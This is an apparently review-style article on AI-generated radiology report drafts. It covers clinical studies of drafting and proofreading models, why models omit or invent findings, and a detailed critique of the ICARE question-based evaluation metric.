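*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra et al., 2024) came closer to the real task. Three readers, one board-certified radiologist and two trainees, reported on 20 chest CT scans, starting from either a normal template or a draft. To simulate AI drafts, GPT-4 inserted the findings from the original reports into a template, then added one to three errors to half of the drafts. Median reporting time was 573 seconds with a template and 435 with a draft. An independent radiologist found about 8 clinically significant errors in the 30 reports started from drafts and 11 in the 29 started from templates, a difference that could easily be chance.

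The result is mildly encouraging, but it provides little evidence about omissions. The platform automatically highlighted any text that described an abnormality, correct or not, so an invented nodule stood out. If GPT-4 left out an effusion, the template's "no pleural effusion" presumably stayed in place without a highlight. The researchers compared drafts with and without planted errors but did not report invented and missing findings separately. The comparison with a template also favors the drafts, since the template describes every patient as normal. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which one of them co-founded.

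Later studies used drafts from real models. In one, described in AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*, five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays. With AIRead's drafts, they were on average 14 seconds faster per image and more sensitive to certain findings. Discussions of omissions tend to leave out this benefit, that a good draft can help a radiologist notice something. In another study, from September 2025, radiologists accepted a growing share of drafts without edits as they worked through the cases, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. The researchers took this as a sign of growing confidence. The radiologists may have learned that the drafts were good, or they may have been checking less, and which one happened can't be determined from the acceptance rate alone.

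The evidence on whether text itself adds to the bias is indirect. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident prose makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer, but none of the studies it identified tested this. In the closest study here, ten readers received a language model's diagnostic advice on 100 chest cases, and the researchers concluded that expertise may protect against persuasive but wrong explanations (AuntMinnie, *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*). But a radiologist who asks for diagnostic advice may read it more critically than a report that is nearly ready to sign.

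### Drafts in daily use at Northwestern

The largest study of drafts in real care is by Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues. Northwestern built its own model, which drafts a report from the X-ray, one earlier X-ray and basic clinical details such as the reason for the exam. The draft was ready in about three seconds and appeared as an optional template. Between November 2023 and April 2024, radiologists wrote 11,980 reports with the model. The researchers compared these with an equal number that the same radiologists had written before first using it.

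Reports took 159.8 seconds on average with an AI draft and 189.2 seconds without one, a saving of 15.5%. Reporting times did not change over the same period for radiologists who did not use the model, so the saving probably wasn't just a general speed-up. Radiologists edited the drafts, changing a number of words equal to a median of 31% of the draft's length for chest X-rays and 63% for other body parts.

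Radiologists rated 800 reports, half written with a draft and half without, not knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in accuracy or in the frequency of omissions. Corrections issued after signing (addenda) were about as rare among the assisted reports, with 17, as among the earlier ones, with 16.

These checks could detect a large fall in quality but not missed urgent findings, the errors that matter most here. Unexpected pneumothoraces serious enough for the radiologist to contact the clinical team appeared in 33 of 97,651 X-rays, or about one in 3,000. At that rate, the 800 reviewed reports would probably contain none, and all 11,980 assisted reports would contain about four. Addenda are also a weak measure because they record only the errors that someone later noticed, and the addendum rate of 0.14% is far below the usual rate of discrepancies in radiology reports.

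No radiologist read the same X-ray both with and without a draft, and the researchers did not randomize the use of drafts. Radiologists could have used drafts mainly for easier X-rays, and the comparison did not account for this because it matched reports only by whether the X-ray was of the chest. The study did not count how many of the model's errors radiologists removed and how many they left in the reports they signed. Most of the authors have patents pending, and one has patents licensed to Northwestern.

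In the same study, the model's drafts failed to flag nine of the 33 serious pneumothoraces. In eight of the nine, the draft wrongly said there was no significant pneumothorax, while the radiologist described it as small, suspected or uncertain. Radiologists reported all 33, but the researchers compiled the list from the radiologists' final reports, so it would not include a pneumothorax that both the model and the radiologist missed.

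### Language models as proofreaders

If radiologists can't reliably catch every error, a hospital could have a second AI system proofread the report before it goes out. Three 2026 studies tested language models that read only the report's text, and their results seem to conflict.

*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and 12 radiologists on 100 Chinese emergency reports containing 64 planted errors. With six example reports in its instructions, the model found 84% of the errors, while the two trainees in the comparison group found 52% and 53%. The model found all 12 omissions with the examples but only three without them. According to the study's table, the trainees found six and five of the 12, although the abstract gives a lower figure for one of them. The model also flagged 207 of 800 real reports, but only 117 of those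 contained a true error.

In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, the Qwen3 model identified and correctly classified 96% of the errors in 300 reports known to contain them, compared with 45% to 67% for three radiologists. About 4.6% of the main hospital's 95,582 reports contained the kind of error the researchers were looking for.

In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) planted one error in each of 1,024 reports. GPT-4.1 noticed that something was wrong in 66.5% of them and Llama 3.3 in 54.0%. The models did best on unsuitable recommendations, such as an urgent scan after a normal X-ray. They did worst on physical impossibilities, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain, which GPT-4.1 noticed in only 34% of MRI reports and 46% of CT reports. Every report contained an error,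 so the study doesn't show how often the models would raise false alarms.

The studies probably disagree mostly because their tests differed. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues gave the models no examples and planted errors that require medical knowledge to spot, while the other two studies mostly used slips that are obviously wrong or contradict another part of the report. The wording of the task also seems to matter a great deal. In the emergency study, a version of Qwen3 found only 33% of the planted errors when it had no examples. All these models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

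A better language model would still not solve omissions, because these studies counted only mismatches between sections of the same report as omissions. The Qwen3 study explicitly excluded findings that are visible on the image but missing from the whole report. The table shows what a proofreader could notice if the patient has a pleural effusion.

| What the report contains | Could a text-only proofreader notice? |
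|---|---|
| Findings describe the effusion, Impression leaves it out | Yes |
| Findings describe the effusion, Impression says "no effusion" | Yes |
| Nothing about effusion, but the doctor asked about it | It could notice the unanswered question, if it also sees the request |
| Nothing about effusion, but last week's report described one | It could notice the gap, if it also sees the earlier report |
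| Nothing about effusion in either section | No |
| "No pleural effusion" in both sections | No |

The last two rows are the silent omission and the false denial, which a report-writing model produces when it misses something on the scan. When a model writes the Impression from its own Findings, the same error usually appears in both, so a proofreader that looks for contradictions won't catch it. That kind of proofreader is better suited to human slips, such as a radiologist dictating "left" in one place and "right" in another. RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* describes a similar project that tested negation, left–right, interval-change and transcription errors.

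Software that analyzes the image can find what the report omits. The European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* describes software that analyzed 25,104 chest X-rays after radiologists had signed the reports. It led to the discovery of clinically relevant missed findings in 0.1% of them, roughly 25 patients, including nodules and pneumothoraces. Hospitals using such a system to check AI drafts would need a different model from the one that wrote them, since the same model would probably miss the same findings again.

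### Which products hospitals can use

In the United States, companies generally need authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software that interprets medical images. Several makers of report-drafting software have announced that they received Breakthrough Device Designation, an earlier step that gives a company more contact with the agency and priority when it applies, but does not allow it to sell the product.

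In March, Cognita's chest X-ray model reportedly became the first generative AI model in radiology to receive the FDA's breakthrough device designation (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*). Aidoc (2026) announced the designation for First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports, on 25 June. Harrison.ai followed in November, according to the company's *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). None of these announcements is an FDA clearance. The FDA is still working out how to regulate generative AI devices, according to an article in Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). The article also quotes a radiologist who worries that automation bias will lead colleagues to accept mediocre drafts.

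AI already drafts some radiology reports in practice. Northwestern used its own model on its own patients in a study that an ethics board approved. DeepHealth, a subsidiary of the imaging company RadNet, launched Reporting Pro in June 2026. According to Imaging Technology News' *DeepHealth Launches Reporting Pro to Automate Radiology Report Writing* (2026), it combines speech recognition with AI-generated findings, measurements and impressions, and includes quality checks. Writing an Impression from a radiologist's dictated findings is a narrower task than drafting a whole report from the image, and a proofreader can catch the kind of omissions it produces.

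## Why the same findings are missed or invented again and again

If a hospital knows why its drafting model keeps missing pneumothoraces, it may be able to fix the model instead of relying on radiologists to catch every miss. Researchers have tested five likely causes, mostly by withholding information from a model or supplying information it lacked, such as the image, the patient's earlier exams or the correct diagnosis. The causes overlap, and several can affect the same model.

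### Most training sentences describe normal anatomy

The radiologists' reports used to train models contain "no pleural effusion" far more often than "moderate pleural effusion". To find out how much of a model's output comes from this imbalance, *ReportQA* tested vision–language models with and without the scan, in two modes. In report mode, the model wrote a whole report, and a language model then used it to answer questions about individual findings. In question mode, the vision–language model answered the questions itself, one at a time.

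Without an image, models in report mode called most findings absent, which is the negative prior bias. In question mode they leaned slightly towards calling findings present. The researchers think the training text explains both. Reports consist largely of routine negatives, whereas medical questions usually concern something suspicious. For example, a question about a nodule often exists because somebody saw one.

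An invented example shows how the two biases cause opposite errors. Suppose that nine out of ten training reports that mention pleural effusion record it as absent, and that an X-ray shows a faint shadow that is four times as likely with an effusion as without one. The odds of an effusion are then 1:9 × 4 = 4:9, a probability of about 31%. A model that always picks the most likely wording will write "no pleural effusion" for every such X-ray, and if its patients resemble those in the training data, it will be wrong about nearly a third of them. Now suppose that the answer about effusion is "yes" six times out of ten in the question-and-answer training data. The same shadow gives odds of 6:1, and the model reports the effusion. But it also answers "yes" when the X-ray is uninformative, because the odds stay at 6:4. Report mode therefore tends to produce omissions, mostly false denials, and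 question mode tends to produce false findings.

The experiment shows that the biases exist without the image, but their link to the training text is inferred. A direct test would retrain a model on fewer normal sentences and check whether the biases shrink. More training on ordinary reports doesn't seem to solve the problem. *ReportQA* trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on brain CT reports and compared it with an untrained version in question mode. The trained model did better on broad questions, such as whether the brain had shrunk, but about the same on specific ones, such as whether the shrinkage was diffuse.

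Some models made little use of the scan. OpenAI's older GPT-4o mini scored higher without the scan than with it in both modes.

Other researchers have found similar behaviour with blank images. In an example from *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (2026), five models, including MAIRA-2 and MedGemma, received a blank image and wrote reports with no abnormal findings. The paper calls this reasonable, since a blank image shows no disease, but adds that a model should ideally ask for a valid X-ray. In a hospital, a normal report on a failed upload would be a serious error. In *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026), the RGRG model, which describes a scan region by region, produced ten descriptions for an all-black image, compared with an average of 12.8 for real scans.

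Models may also rely more on patterns from their training text as a report gets longer. *CWCD* (2026) found that, on 100 chest X-rays, LLaVA-Rad's attention to the image fell sharply as the report went on, while its attention to the earlier text rose. Attention is an imperfect guide to what determines a word, but a controlled experiment in *Rethinking Radiology Report Generation* also found that models relied less on the image as the amount of text increased. If this is right, a draft that opens with three sentences describing normal findings is more likely to continue with a fourth, and findings that usually come late in a report, such as rib fractures, may be missed more often. Both papers suggest breaking the report up by topic or category.

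Negative prior bias cannot explain every error pattern. In Seoul, MedGemma wrote whole reports but often invented lung opacities, and all five models reported too many enlarged hearts.

### Training reports mention exams the model never receives

Models learn from their training reports to invent comparisons with earlier exams. Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of this in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*. Their model, RadTex, wrote each report from a single X-ray, yet 43.0% of the reports referred to earlier exams.

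They then deleted every training sentence containing "prior" or "compar" and retrained the model. The invented references fell by 99.8%, but label F1 also fell by 4.0%. Label F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall for a standard list of findings. Training on the cleaned text also made the model slightly better at classifying images.

The 99.8% is less impressive than it looks, because Quigley and colleagues used the same word search to clean the training text and to count the errors. The final model was trained on the cleaned text, but its published sample still describes the centre of the chest as "stable in appearance" and mentions a "residual" effusion. Both phrases imply an earlier exam, but neither contains the search terms. For the same reason, the original 43.0% was probably too low.

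*LLM-RG4* (2024) lists several kinds of statement that no one could infer from a single image, including comparisons, past procedures and conversations with other doctors, but warns that deleting them all leaves a report with far less useful information. The alternative is to give the model the information missing from the image.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, trained two versions of MedGemma. One received a single image per exam. The other also received any additional views, the reason for the exam, the technique and up to two earlier studies, when available. The researchers then tested both versions without the extra information, so any comparison with an earlier study had to be invented.

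| Section of the report | Trained on the image alone | Trained with clinical context |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 22.9% of 2,668 reports | 10.7% |
| Impression | 43.8% of 3,955 reports | 25.8% |

The percentages are the shares of reports containing at least one of 33 words or phrases that suggest change over time. The context-trained version probably did better because the comparisons in its training reports usually came with the earlier exams, so it learned to write "unchanged" mainly when it had something to compare. Bannur and colleagues had found the same effect with MAIRA-2. Training with context did little harm to accuracy, unlike Quigley and colleagues' deletions. On the main test set, the context-trained version scored 40.6 out of 100 on clinical content in the Findings, compared with 40.2 for the other version, but about one point lower on the Impression. When it also received the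 context at test time, it scored 3.2 points higher than the other version on the Findings and 4.4 points higher on the Impression.

The word count is rough because the list includes "increased" and "developing", which can describe a single image. Some of the hits may be harmless, but about a quarter of the Impressions contained a listed word. Models that accept earlier exams, including the one by Mall and colleagues, will regularly be used for patients who have none, so developers should test them on those patients separately.

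### Rare findings have few examples

A model may train on thousands of effusions but only a handful of cases of some rarer condition. Rarity also affects whether a missed finding is denied or just not mentioned. Radiologists routinely write "no effusion" and "no pneumothorax", so a model that defaults to normal will write the same even when they are present. Because radiologists seldom write "no granuloma", a report from the same model will usually not mention a granuloma at all.

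Quigley and colleagues found that the more often a finding appeared in RadTex's training data, the higher the model's precision for it, meaning the share of its reports of that finding that were correct. They suggest that more balanced training data would reduce invented findings. The correlation gives this only limited support, because precision is lower for rare findings even if a model is equally good at detecting every finding. Suppose a model detects 60% of cases of each finding and wrongly reports it in 5% of patients without it. If 300 of 1,000 patients have a finding, the model makes 180 true reports and 35 false ones, a precision of 84%. If only 20 have it, the model makes 12 true reports and 49 false ones, a precision of 20%. Quigley and colleagues saw similar trends for other models and metrics. A trend in recall would be better evidence, since recall doesn't depend on how common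 a finding is.

Similarly, according to *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (2026), vision–language models that write CT reports tend to reproduce common wording for normal findings and leave out rarer lung findings, such as consolidation. The paper's own system, CLarGen, described such findings correctly in a published example, though its developers chose that example.

One remedy is to supply written medical knowledge about findings that are rare in the model's training data. In *Hallucination Mitigating for Medical Report Generation*, Zhao, Xia and Li (2026) collected 100,000 factual sentences from existing reports. For each image, their system retrieves the ten most relevant, keeps the five that best fit the patient's history and passes them to the model. Training also rewards the model for matching the reference report. On MIMIC-CXR, recall was 0.436, compared with 0.348 for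 the best earlier system in their comparison, but precision was 0.394, compared with 0.458. The model found more, but a larger share of what it reported was wrong, even though the method was meant to reduce hallucination. The scores also pool all findings, so we can't tell from them whether the rare ones improved.

### Retrieved reports carry their findings into the draft

Some systems retrieve reports on similar X-rays and give them to the model as examples. The model may then copy another patient's findings. Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts*, call this retrieval-induced hallucination and count a case when an unsupported finding in the draft also appears in a retrieved report.

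The pilot covered 100 X-ray studies from MIMIC-CXR. A general-purpose model, LLaVA-1.5, wrote each report three times, once from the image alone, once with the reports on the three most similar X-rays from a pool of 400, and once with deliberately mismatched reports.

| | Image only | Similar reports | Mismatched reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label F1 | 0.201 | 0.402 | 0.043 |
| Reports with an unsupported finding | 32% | 80% | 98% |
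| Reports with an unsupported finding that is also in a retrieved report | 0% | 76% | 98% |
| Omission rate | 80% | 74% | 78% |

Retrieving similar reports doubled the F1 score but also more than doubled the share of drafts with an unsupported finding. A developer who looked only at F1 would conclude that retrieval was a clear success.

Three reports contain many findings, so some will probably match a draft by chance. To measure this, Idoko and colleagues compared the image-only drafts with the retrieved reports that the model had not received. Only 18% of the image-only drafts shared an unsupported finding with those reports, so chance explains less than a quarter of the 76%. The model also often copied wording. Of the drafts it wrote with similar reports, 95% contained a run of at least eight words that appeared in a retrieved report but not in the reference. One copied phrase was "right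 breast is absent".

The lookup step is part of the problem. It matches X-rays mainly by anatomy and by how the technician took them, not by disease, so it retrieved at least one abnormal report for 24 of the 28 normal X-rays. Using only the closest matches wouldn't help much, because unsupported findings were about as common among the most similar matches as among the least similar. A simulated filter kept only reports whose findings overlapped enough with the patient's own. It removed 61% of the unsupported findings available for copying and none of the useful ones, but it relied on the correct findings, which nobody has for a new patient. With the model's own image-only draft in their place, the share of true findings covered by the retrieved reports fell from 60% to 16%.

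LLaVA-1.5 is an old model with no radiology training, and the pool of 400 studies was small, so the 76% is weak evidence about modern radiology systems. However, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*. Adding only their retrieval component to a report-writing model raised recall on MIMIC-CXR from 0.490 to 0.547, but it also raised the hallucination rate from 41.5% to 46.0%. That rate counts only false findings on a fixed list. It was 39.1% for their full system, RG-MVR, which also weighs the retrieved text against the image and predicts a diagnosis before writing the report.

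### The diagnosis is wrong before the writing starts

RG-MVR makes its diagnosis in two steps, predicting first whether the report should mention each finding, then whether the finding is present, absent or uncertain. Fan and colleagues separated the steps because a single prediction tends to favour "not mentioned", the most common answer in the training data. The language model then writes the report guided by both predictions, so it may faithfully repeat a wrong one.

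To test this, Fan and colleagues replaced the predictions with correct labels taken from the reference reports. They used 22 X-ray examinations from a hospital in Dalian, China, where the model, trained on Boston data, did very badly. Label F1 rose from 0.071 to 0.462, and the hallucination rate fell from 87.5% to 26.3%. The published rates correspond to the following counts, out of 23 positive labels in the reference reports.

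| Labels given to the language model | Positive labels in the drafts | Supported by the reference | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own predictions | 24 | 3 | 21 |
| Correct labels | 19 | 14 | 5 |

Most of the errors therefore came from the diagnosis. Some came from the writing, since even when the model was given the right answers, its drafts left out nine of the 23 positive labels and added five unsupported ones.

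The experiment overstates the improvement a hospital could expect, because the correct labels came from the same reports that the researchers then used for scoring. Fan and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound. A stricter score, which also covers how the report relates findings to one another and to the anatomy, did not improve (0.080 with correct labels and 0.082 without). The experiment used only 22 examinations from one hospital, so it can't show how much of the misdiagnosis came from the unfamiliar X-rays and reporting style. The same model had an F1 of 0.483 on Boston data, so wrong diagnoses may matter less where a model works on familiar images.

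Two physicians also reviewed reports on these 22 examinations, but they compared RG-MVR with a simpler baseline and did not assess the version with correct labels. They found at least one incorrect or unsupported statement in 20 of RG-MVR's reports and in all 22 of the baseline's. Unsupported comparisons with earlier exams appeared in nine of RG-MVR's reports and 20 of the baseline's, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Unsupported statements about devices or procedures appeared in seven of RG-MVR's reports and 15 of the baseline's.

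The physician review is weak evidence. Fan and colleagues could not confirm which files the physicians had seen or whether they were blinded, and they matched the text afterwards to identify which model had written each report. The two physicians also agreed on every yes-or-no item and wrote identical notes on missed findings in 21 of 22 cases for each model. Doctors working separately rarely choose the same words, so this may be one review instead of two.

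### Asking one question at a time

Models sometimes detect a finding but leave it out when they write a full report. In *ReportQA*, the Qwen3.5 models did consistently better on brain CT when answering questions from the scan than when writing reports from it. The larger models were not consistently better than the smaller ones at writing reports. If a model correctly answers "Is there a bleed?" but doesn't mention the bleed in its report, the problem is in the writing, and generating the report from questions might fix it.

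*QRad*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes a model that does this. The researchers converted radiologists' reports into question-answer pairs and trained the model to write a list of questions, answer them and join the answers into a report. Its score on RadGraph-F1, which measures how many findings and relations two reports share, improved by 10.5%. The researchers attribute the gain to separating the choice of topics from the facts, so that training no longer penalizes an answer for covering topics in a different order from the radiologist.

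The model can also attach a confidence score to a finding, which an ordinary draft doesn't provide. A hospital could then set a separate threshold for each finding, for example by flagging a possible pneumothorax at 20% confidence but a granuloma only at 80%. If the scores are reliable, this could directly counter a bias towards "absent".

*QRad* still leaves the choice of questions to the model. If it doesn't ask about the ribs, the report won't mention a rib fracture, so the bias towards common topics could move from the answers to the questions. A doctor can ask for more detail afterwards, but only about topics they think of. A fixed list of questions would make sure such topics were covered, at the risk of more false findings. *ReportQA* has nearly 100 questions per report. If 80 of them concerned findings that the patient didn't have, and the model wrongly answered "yes" to 5% of those,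 the report would contain four false findings. *ReportQA* suggests training on more questions whose correct answer is "no", but reports no results for this. Its questions also came partly from the radiologist's report, so some directed the model to findings that the radiologist had already seen.

*CliQ-RRG* (Raghaw, Dar and colleagues, 2026) uses questions differently. Its system writes an ordinary report from the X-ray, adds related medical knowledge, and then has a language model rewrite the result as yes-or-no questions with answers. Any finding that the first draft misses will probably be missing from the questions too. On MIMIC-CXR the system had a label F1 of 0.610, compared with 0.592 for the best earlier system in the paper's table, but this score is for the report before the rewriting, so the questions can't have contributed to it. In the same table, the system from *A Chain of Diagnosis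 Framework for Accurate and Explainable Radiology Report Generation* (Jin, Che and colleagues, 2025), which *CliQ-RRG* classes as question-style, scored only 0.479, below several systems that write ordinary reports.

A senior radiologist checked 500 of CliQ-RRG's question–answer pairs against the reference reports and judged 467 fully acceptable, 31 clinically acceptable and two hallucinated. This hallucination rate of 0.4% is hard to reconcile with a label precision of about 60% for the underlying reports. The rate may be so low because many of the pairs concerned normal findings, which are easy to get right. The check also covered only the questions in these pairs, so it couldn't detect silent omissions.

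The gains from question-by-question generation are therefore real, but most are averages over all findings, so they don't show whether models improved on the findings they usually miss. A better test would have one model report on the same scans with and without question-by-question generation, using a fixed list of questions, and check the reports against CT to count how often each finding was missed or invented.

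## Comparing two reports by asking both the same questions

Questions can also help to grade a report after a model has written it. Automatic grading usually compares the generated report with the reference report and calculates one similarity score, which can't show whether the model left something out or made something up.

Suppose a reference report describes a small pleural effusion and a normal heart. One generated report mentions only the heart. Another mentions both, but adds a lung nodule that isn't there. Each differs from the reference by one finding, so conventional text metrics may score them about the same, although the first could leave a patient untreated and the second could lead to a needless CT scan. *Beyond Report Imitation* (2026), a paper on ultrasound reports, makes the same criticism of these metrics.

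This happens with real models too. When Corbière and colleagues scored ten models on chest X-rays from the public IU X-ray collection, CheXOne and the larger version of Lingshu each made about 0.44 significant errors per report. CheXOne missed 0.26 findings per report and added 0.18 unsupported ones, while Lingshu missed 0.33 and added 0.11. From the totals alone, a developer would think the two models were equally good and would not know which problem to fix in either.

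Single scores also have trouble separating serious errors from harmless rewording. In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 400 pairs of reports, half with a clinically significant error and half with only harmless differences. BLEU, which counts shared runs of words, correctly classified 19% of each half, far worse than chance. This is probably because changing "left" to "right" alters one word, while a harmless paraphrase can alter a whole sentence. CheXbert, which compares a fixed list of findings, got just under half right.

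### How ICARE works

Comparing two texts by answering the same questions from each comes from research on automatic summaries. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) uses a program to write questions about a news article and about its summary, then tries to answer each question from the other text. Questions about the article show what the summary left out, and questions about the summary show what it got wrong. *MQAG* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses multiple-choice questions with four options instead, so a program can compare the chosen options without deciding whether "fluid around the lung" and "pleural effusion" mean the same thing.

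Dua, Kwon and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to radiology in *Clinically Grounded Agent-based Report Evaluation*. Their method, ICARE (Interpretable and Clinically-grounded Agent-based Report Evaluation), compares a reference report with a generated report on the same scan.

1. Each report gets its own agent, which is a copy of the language model Llama 3.1 70B that sees only that report.
2. Each agent writes multiple-choice questions about its report. Every question has four options, one of them correct.
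3. The language model answers each question once with the report and once without it. ICARE keeps the question only if the model is right with the report and wrong without it.
4. A program shuffles the four options, both before and after this filter.
5. Each agent answers both sets of questions, the ones it wrote and the ones the other agent wrote, using only its own report.
6. A program counts how often the two agents chose the same option.

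The answer options are shuffled because the correct answers tended to fall on particular letters, such as B. Without shuffling, a language model that tends to guess B would be right too often.

The score for the questions from the reference report is called ICARE-GT, where GT stands for "ground truth". For one pair of reports, the formula is:

ICARE-GT = (1/n) × Σ I(R(q) = G(q))

The sum runs over the n questions from the reference report that passed the filter. For each question q, the agent with the reference report chose option R(q), and the agent with the generated report chose option G(q). I equals 1 if the two options are the same and 0 if they differ. ICARE-GEN uses the same formula on the questions from the generated report. ICARE-AVG is the average of the two scores, (ICARE-GT + ICARE-GEN)/2, so it has the same weakness as any other single score.

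To score a model on a whole dataset, Dua and colleagues pool the questions from all patients and apply the same formula, rather than averaging the patients' scores. Suppose the agents agree on all five of one patient's questions and on ten of another patient's 20. The average of the two scores is 75%, but the pooled score is 15/25, or 60%. Reports on abnormal scans probably have more questions that pass the filter, since their contents are harder to guess, so the pooled score should give sick patients more weight.

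### How many questions survive the filter

Dua and colleagues tested three report-writing models on IU X-ray: MAIRA-2 and two baseline models from the CheXpert Plus project. The first baseline had trained on MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, and the second on both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus. Each set contained 23,600 questions, or 40 for each of 590 reports.

| Questions written from | Right with the report | Right without it | Kept | Kept per report |
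|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference reports | 98% | 69% | 30% | 12 |
| Reports by the first baseline | 98% | 77% | 22% | 9 |
| Reports by the second baseline | 99% | 73% | 26% | 10 |
| Reports by MAIRA-2 | 98% | 66% | 33% | 13 |

A language model that had never seen the report did much better than the 25% expected from random guessing, probably because most of the questions were about normal findings and "normal" is usually the right guess. The paper's text gives 22% to 33% as the share of questions the model could answer without the report, but according to the paper's table, that is the share ICARE kept.

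The table also suggests how formulaic each model's reports were. Llama could guess 77% of the answers for the first baseline but only 66% for MAIRA-2. ICARE-GEN is therefore based on about nine questions per report for the first baseline and 13 for MAIRA-2.

### The worked example again

The invented reports from the first section illustrate how the scoring works. Both describe a normal heart and no pneumothorax, but the generated report incorrectly rules out the small left effusion, omits the granuloma and adds atelectasis "unchanged from prior". The questions and answers below are also invented, with six questions per report instead of ICARE's 40.

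These are the questions from the reference report:

| Question | Correct answer | Guess without a report | Kept? | Answer from the generated report | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the heart? | Normal | Normal | No | | |
| Is there a pneumothorax? | No | No | No | | |
| Which of these four conditions does the report rule out? | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia | Yes | Pneumothorax | Yes |
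| Which side is the pleural effusion on? | Left | Neither | Yes | Neither | No |
| How large is the pleural effusion? | Small | There is none | Yes | There is none | No |
| Which lobe contains the calcified granuloma? | Right upper | Right lower | Yes | Right lower (a guess) | No |

The agents agree on one of the four remaining questions, so ICARE-GT is 25%. These are the questions from the generated report:

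| Question | Correct answer | Guess without a report | Kept? | Answer from the reference report | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the heart? | Normal | Normal | No | | |
| Is there a pleural effusion? | No | No | No | | |
| How severe is the atelectasis? | Mild | Mild | No | | |
| Which of these four conditions does the report rule out? | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia | Yes | Pneumothorax | Yes |
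| What is abnormal at the lung bases? | Atelectasis | Pneumonia | Yes | Nothing | No |
| How have the lung bases changed since the earlier exam? | Unchanged | Worse | Yes | Worse (a guess) | No |

The agents agree on one of three, so ICARE-GEN is 33%, and ICARE-AVG is 29%.

The most dangerous statement in the generated report, "no pleural effusion", has no effect on ICARE-GEN. The filter removes the question about it from the second table because Llama can guess "no" without a report. The false statement still lowers ICARE-GT, because some questions written from the reference report are about the effusion, which nobody would guess was there.

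The example also shows that the gap between the two scores depends partly on how many questions the agent happens to write about each finding. Counting statements, as in the first section, gave the same generated report a precision of 40% and a recall of 50%, which makes invention look like the bigger problem. ICARE makes omission look slightly worse because two of its questions are about the effusion. With only one, ICARE-GT would also be 33%, and there would be no gap. These chance differences should matter less over thousands of questions, but an agent that regularly writes more questions about some findings than others would still skew the result.

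### Precision and recall are the wrong way round

In the original paper, Dua and colleagues call ICARE-GT a proxy for precision and ICARE-GEN a proxy for recall, which reverses the usual definitions. ICARE-GEN corresponds to precision because its questions come from the generated report, and ICARE-GT corresponds to recall because its questions come from the reference report.

Other work follows the usual definitions of precision and recall. In RadFact, the scoring method Bannur and colleagues built for MAIRA-2, hallucinations lower precision and omissions lower recall. Scialom and colleagues likewise calculate precision with questions drawn from the text being evaluated and recall with questions drawn from the source.

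Only the labels are wrong. Dua and colleagues are right that ICARE-GT measures how much of the radiologist's information the model preserved, and right to link a low score to omissions. But a developer who read only that a model had low "precision" might train it to make fewer claims, which would probably lead to more omissions.

### What the filter does to omissions

Without the filter, a model could leave out almost everything and still get a fairly high ICARE-GT score. Llama correctly answered 69% of the questions from the reference reports without seeing any report, so an agent given a blank report would have agreed with the reference about 69% of the time.

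The filter removes the questions that made this possible and keeps those for which the model's default guess is wrong. If the generated report doesn't mention a finding, its agent has little more information about that finding than it had with no report, so it will often repeat the same wrong guess. In the example, the agent guesses "right lower lobe" for the granuloma both times. Omitting a finding therefore usually lowers ICARE-GT.

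Some omissions will still go undetected because the agent guesses the right answer. Suppose the model has no information about where a granuloma is and picks one of four lobes at random. The question has a three in four chance of passing the filter, and if it passes, the agent with the generated report has a one in four chance of picking the correct lobe. If a generated report conveyed the answers to six of ten questions and its agent guessed one of the other four correctly, ICARE-GT would be 70% instead of 60%.

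The filter also discards some questions that matter. Even if the doctor ordered the X-ray to look for a pneumothorax, Llama would probably answer "no pneumothorax" without a report. ICARE would then drop the question, and a generated report that never mentioned a pneumothorax would not score lower for the omission.

The filter also depends on the language model. A model that is better at predicting what radiologists write would remove more questions, so ICARE scores computed with different language models may not be comparable.

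### Contradiction, silence and forced guesses

A disagreement doesn't show what kind of error caused it. The agents disagree about the side of the effusion because the generated report denies the effusion, and about the granuloma because the generated report doesn't mention it. ICARE counts each as one disagreement, although a false denial is more likely to mislead the referrer. A finding on the wrong side causes disagreements in both directions. The table shows the effect each kind of error should usually have, given how the filter works.

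| Error in the generated report | ICARE-GT | ICARE-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Silent omission | Falls | Little change |
| False denial | Falls | Little change, because the filter usually drops the question |
| False finding | Little change | Falls |
| Wrong side or wrong severity | Falls | Falls |
| Prior-comparison hallucination | Little change | Falls, unless the other agent guesses the same answer |

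A low ICARE-GT with a high ICARE-GEN therefore points to omission. If both scores are low, the model may be making both kinds of error, or it may be finding the right abnormalities and describing them wrongly. Someone would have to read the questions to tell which, and ICARE allows this because every score can be traced to particular questions and answers.

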